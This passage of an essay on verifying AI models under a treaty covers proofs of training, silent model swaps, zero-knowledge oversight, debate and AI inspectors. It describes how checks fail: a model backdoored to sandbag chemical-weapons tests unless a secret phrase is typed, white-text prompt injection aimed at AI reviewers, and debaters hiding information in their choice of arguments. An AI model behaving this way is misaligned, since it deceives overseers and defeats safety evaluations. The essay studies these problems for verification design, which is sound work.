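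Proofs that the host used an agreed training method exist only for small models. Xia and colleagues list a system that confirms each training step protected the privacy of the people in the data, and it has handled models with up to 11.2 million weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses. It does not use the training history, so the computation needed does not depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation it covers took 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens. The host also has to commit to the weights once, which took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion weights. If that rate held, committing to a trillion weights would take about a day and a half. A good result would suggest that the host trained the model, but it would not show whether the training included forbidden data.

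The search of the training data is also limited because, like a check against the OPCW's library of chemical agents, it would find only what someone had thought to list.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A host could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research suggests requiring that the weights and code tested be verifiably the same as those used in training or deployment. Commercial practice falls far short of this. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents of nine companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Most published detailed test results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the model described in the safety report. DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that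 name several times.

These companies had no treaty to comply with, so the finding shows what is missing today, not what is possible. A cryptographic commitment to the weights would solve part of the problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that uses such a commitment to tie a host to one model, and reduces computation by accepting answers that are only approximately right. The method should detect a very different model, but perhaps not a slightly altered one.

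The weights are also only part of what a customer uses. A company can change the model's hidden instructions, its safety filters or the tools it can call, and the hash of the weights will stay the same. Song's commitment therefore covers the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word as well as the weights. But if every change required a new test, a company that adjusted its service every week would have to be tested every week. Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring disclosure or a new test only when the model's abilities, its behaviour or an important component changes. The parties would have to agree on which changes qualify.

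In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty methods of governing AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major companies already sell or run, but Ansari judged none adequate against a capable state that operated the model itself and was willing to lie about which model it was serving.

### Tests that need a judge

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but if the test asks the model for instructions to make a nerve agent, someone has to judge whether they would work.

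*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2 October 2026) examines checks that depend on an outside source of answers, such as an expert or a laboratory. It proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for every such check, even if the inspector has plenty of time.

An example from drug discovery illustrates the proof. The host claims to know a molecule that passes a set of laboratory tests but won't name it. A cheating host could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed, and then follow the same steps as an honest host, sending messages that look just the same. The inspector could expose the cheat only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which would require knowing which one it was. A method that reliably catches cheats must therefore give away the secret.

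The proof rules out only a method that works in all cases, so some expert-marked tests might not leak. It also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, unlike real laboratory results.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem. If the expert signs each judgement, the host can prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed judgements and that they add up to a pass. The inspector never sees the model's answers, but the expert does, and both sides have to trust her to judge honestly and keep the answers secret. Her role is a smaller version of the one Coe and Vaynman give a neutral third party, because she sees the answers but never the weights.

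Another idea is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge who decides between them. The impossibility proof covers debate too. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found a further leak in a mathematical model of one debate procedure. An AI debater usually has several accurate ways to make its case, and it can use its choice among them to pass on information about something else. Each choice reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. At a hypothetical rate of a hundredth of a bit per round, 1,000 rounds would reveal ten bits, even if the verdict was correct and every statement was close to the truth. An extra consistency check reduced this leak but did not eliminate it.

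A treaty should therefore release the verdict and keep the transcript sealed.

### An AI system as the inspector

The judge could also be an AI system, which MIRI suggests could carry out evaluations without leaking sensitive data. Both governments might examine the system, seal it in a room with the host's model and training records, and let it report only whether the host had complied. They could then erase it, a great advantage over a human inspector, because nobody can show what a person remembers after a visit.

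An AI inspector would be difficult to trust. Nobody can read a modern model's billions of numbers like a design drawing, so whoever trained it could have hidden a habit of approving certain hosts. The host also supplies the documents that the system reads, and could plant instructions in them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses this second problem for research grants, where an applicant might use invisible white text to tell an AI reviewer to give top marks. Bicakci's design removes hidden text and records what it removed, but he says that such attacks remain unsolved.

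The AI system might not need to be trusted by both sides. If only a single yes or no leaves the room, the host can tolerate a system its rival built, much as it could tolerate the inspector's processor at a data centre's gateway. But the inspector would then be bringing her own country's weights into the host's building, so both sides would have a model to protect. A "no" without reasons would also be hard to act on. The host would demand an explanation, and a useful one would probably contain secrets.

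### Does the test measure danger?

All these methods can show that a particular model got a particular result, but they can't show that the test measures whether the model is dangerous. Bicakci makes the same distinction about signed results, which show that the right model processed the right material but not that its judgement was good.

A host could cheat the test without tampering with the equipment. It could train a model to answer questions about chemical weapons badly unless the user typed a secret phrase. The lamp would turn green for that model, and the hash would match afterwards because the tested model and the one in use would be identical.

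A test could be misleading even if the host is honest. Ansari points out that a model can do more when it makes many attempts, reasons for longer or works with tools. In his example, repeated attempts might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶. So a model that failed to plan an attack in one short answer might succeed after a week of trying.

MIRI says that the science of evaluation is at an early stage and that AI abilities are advancing faster than evaluators can test for them. It thinks evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development. In that case, good tests would be available only after governments had signed the agreement, so the first inspections would have to rely on weaker tests.
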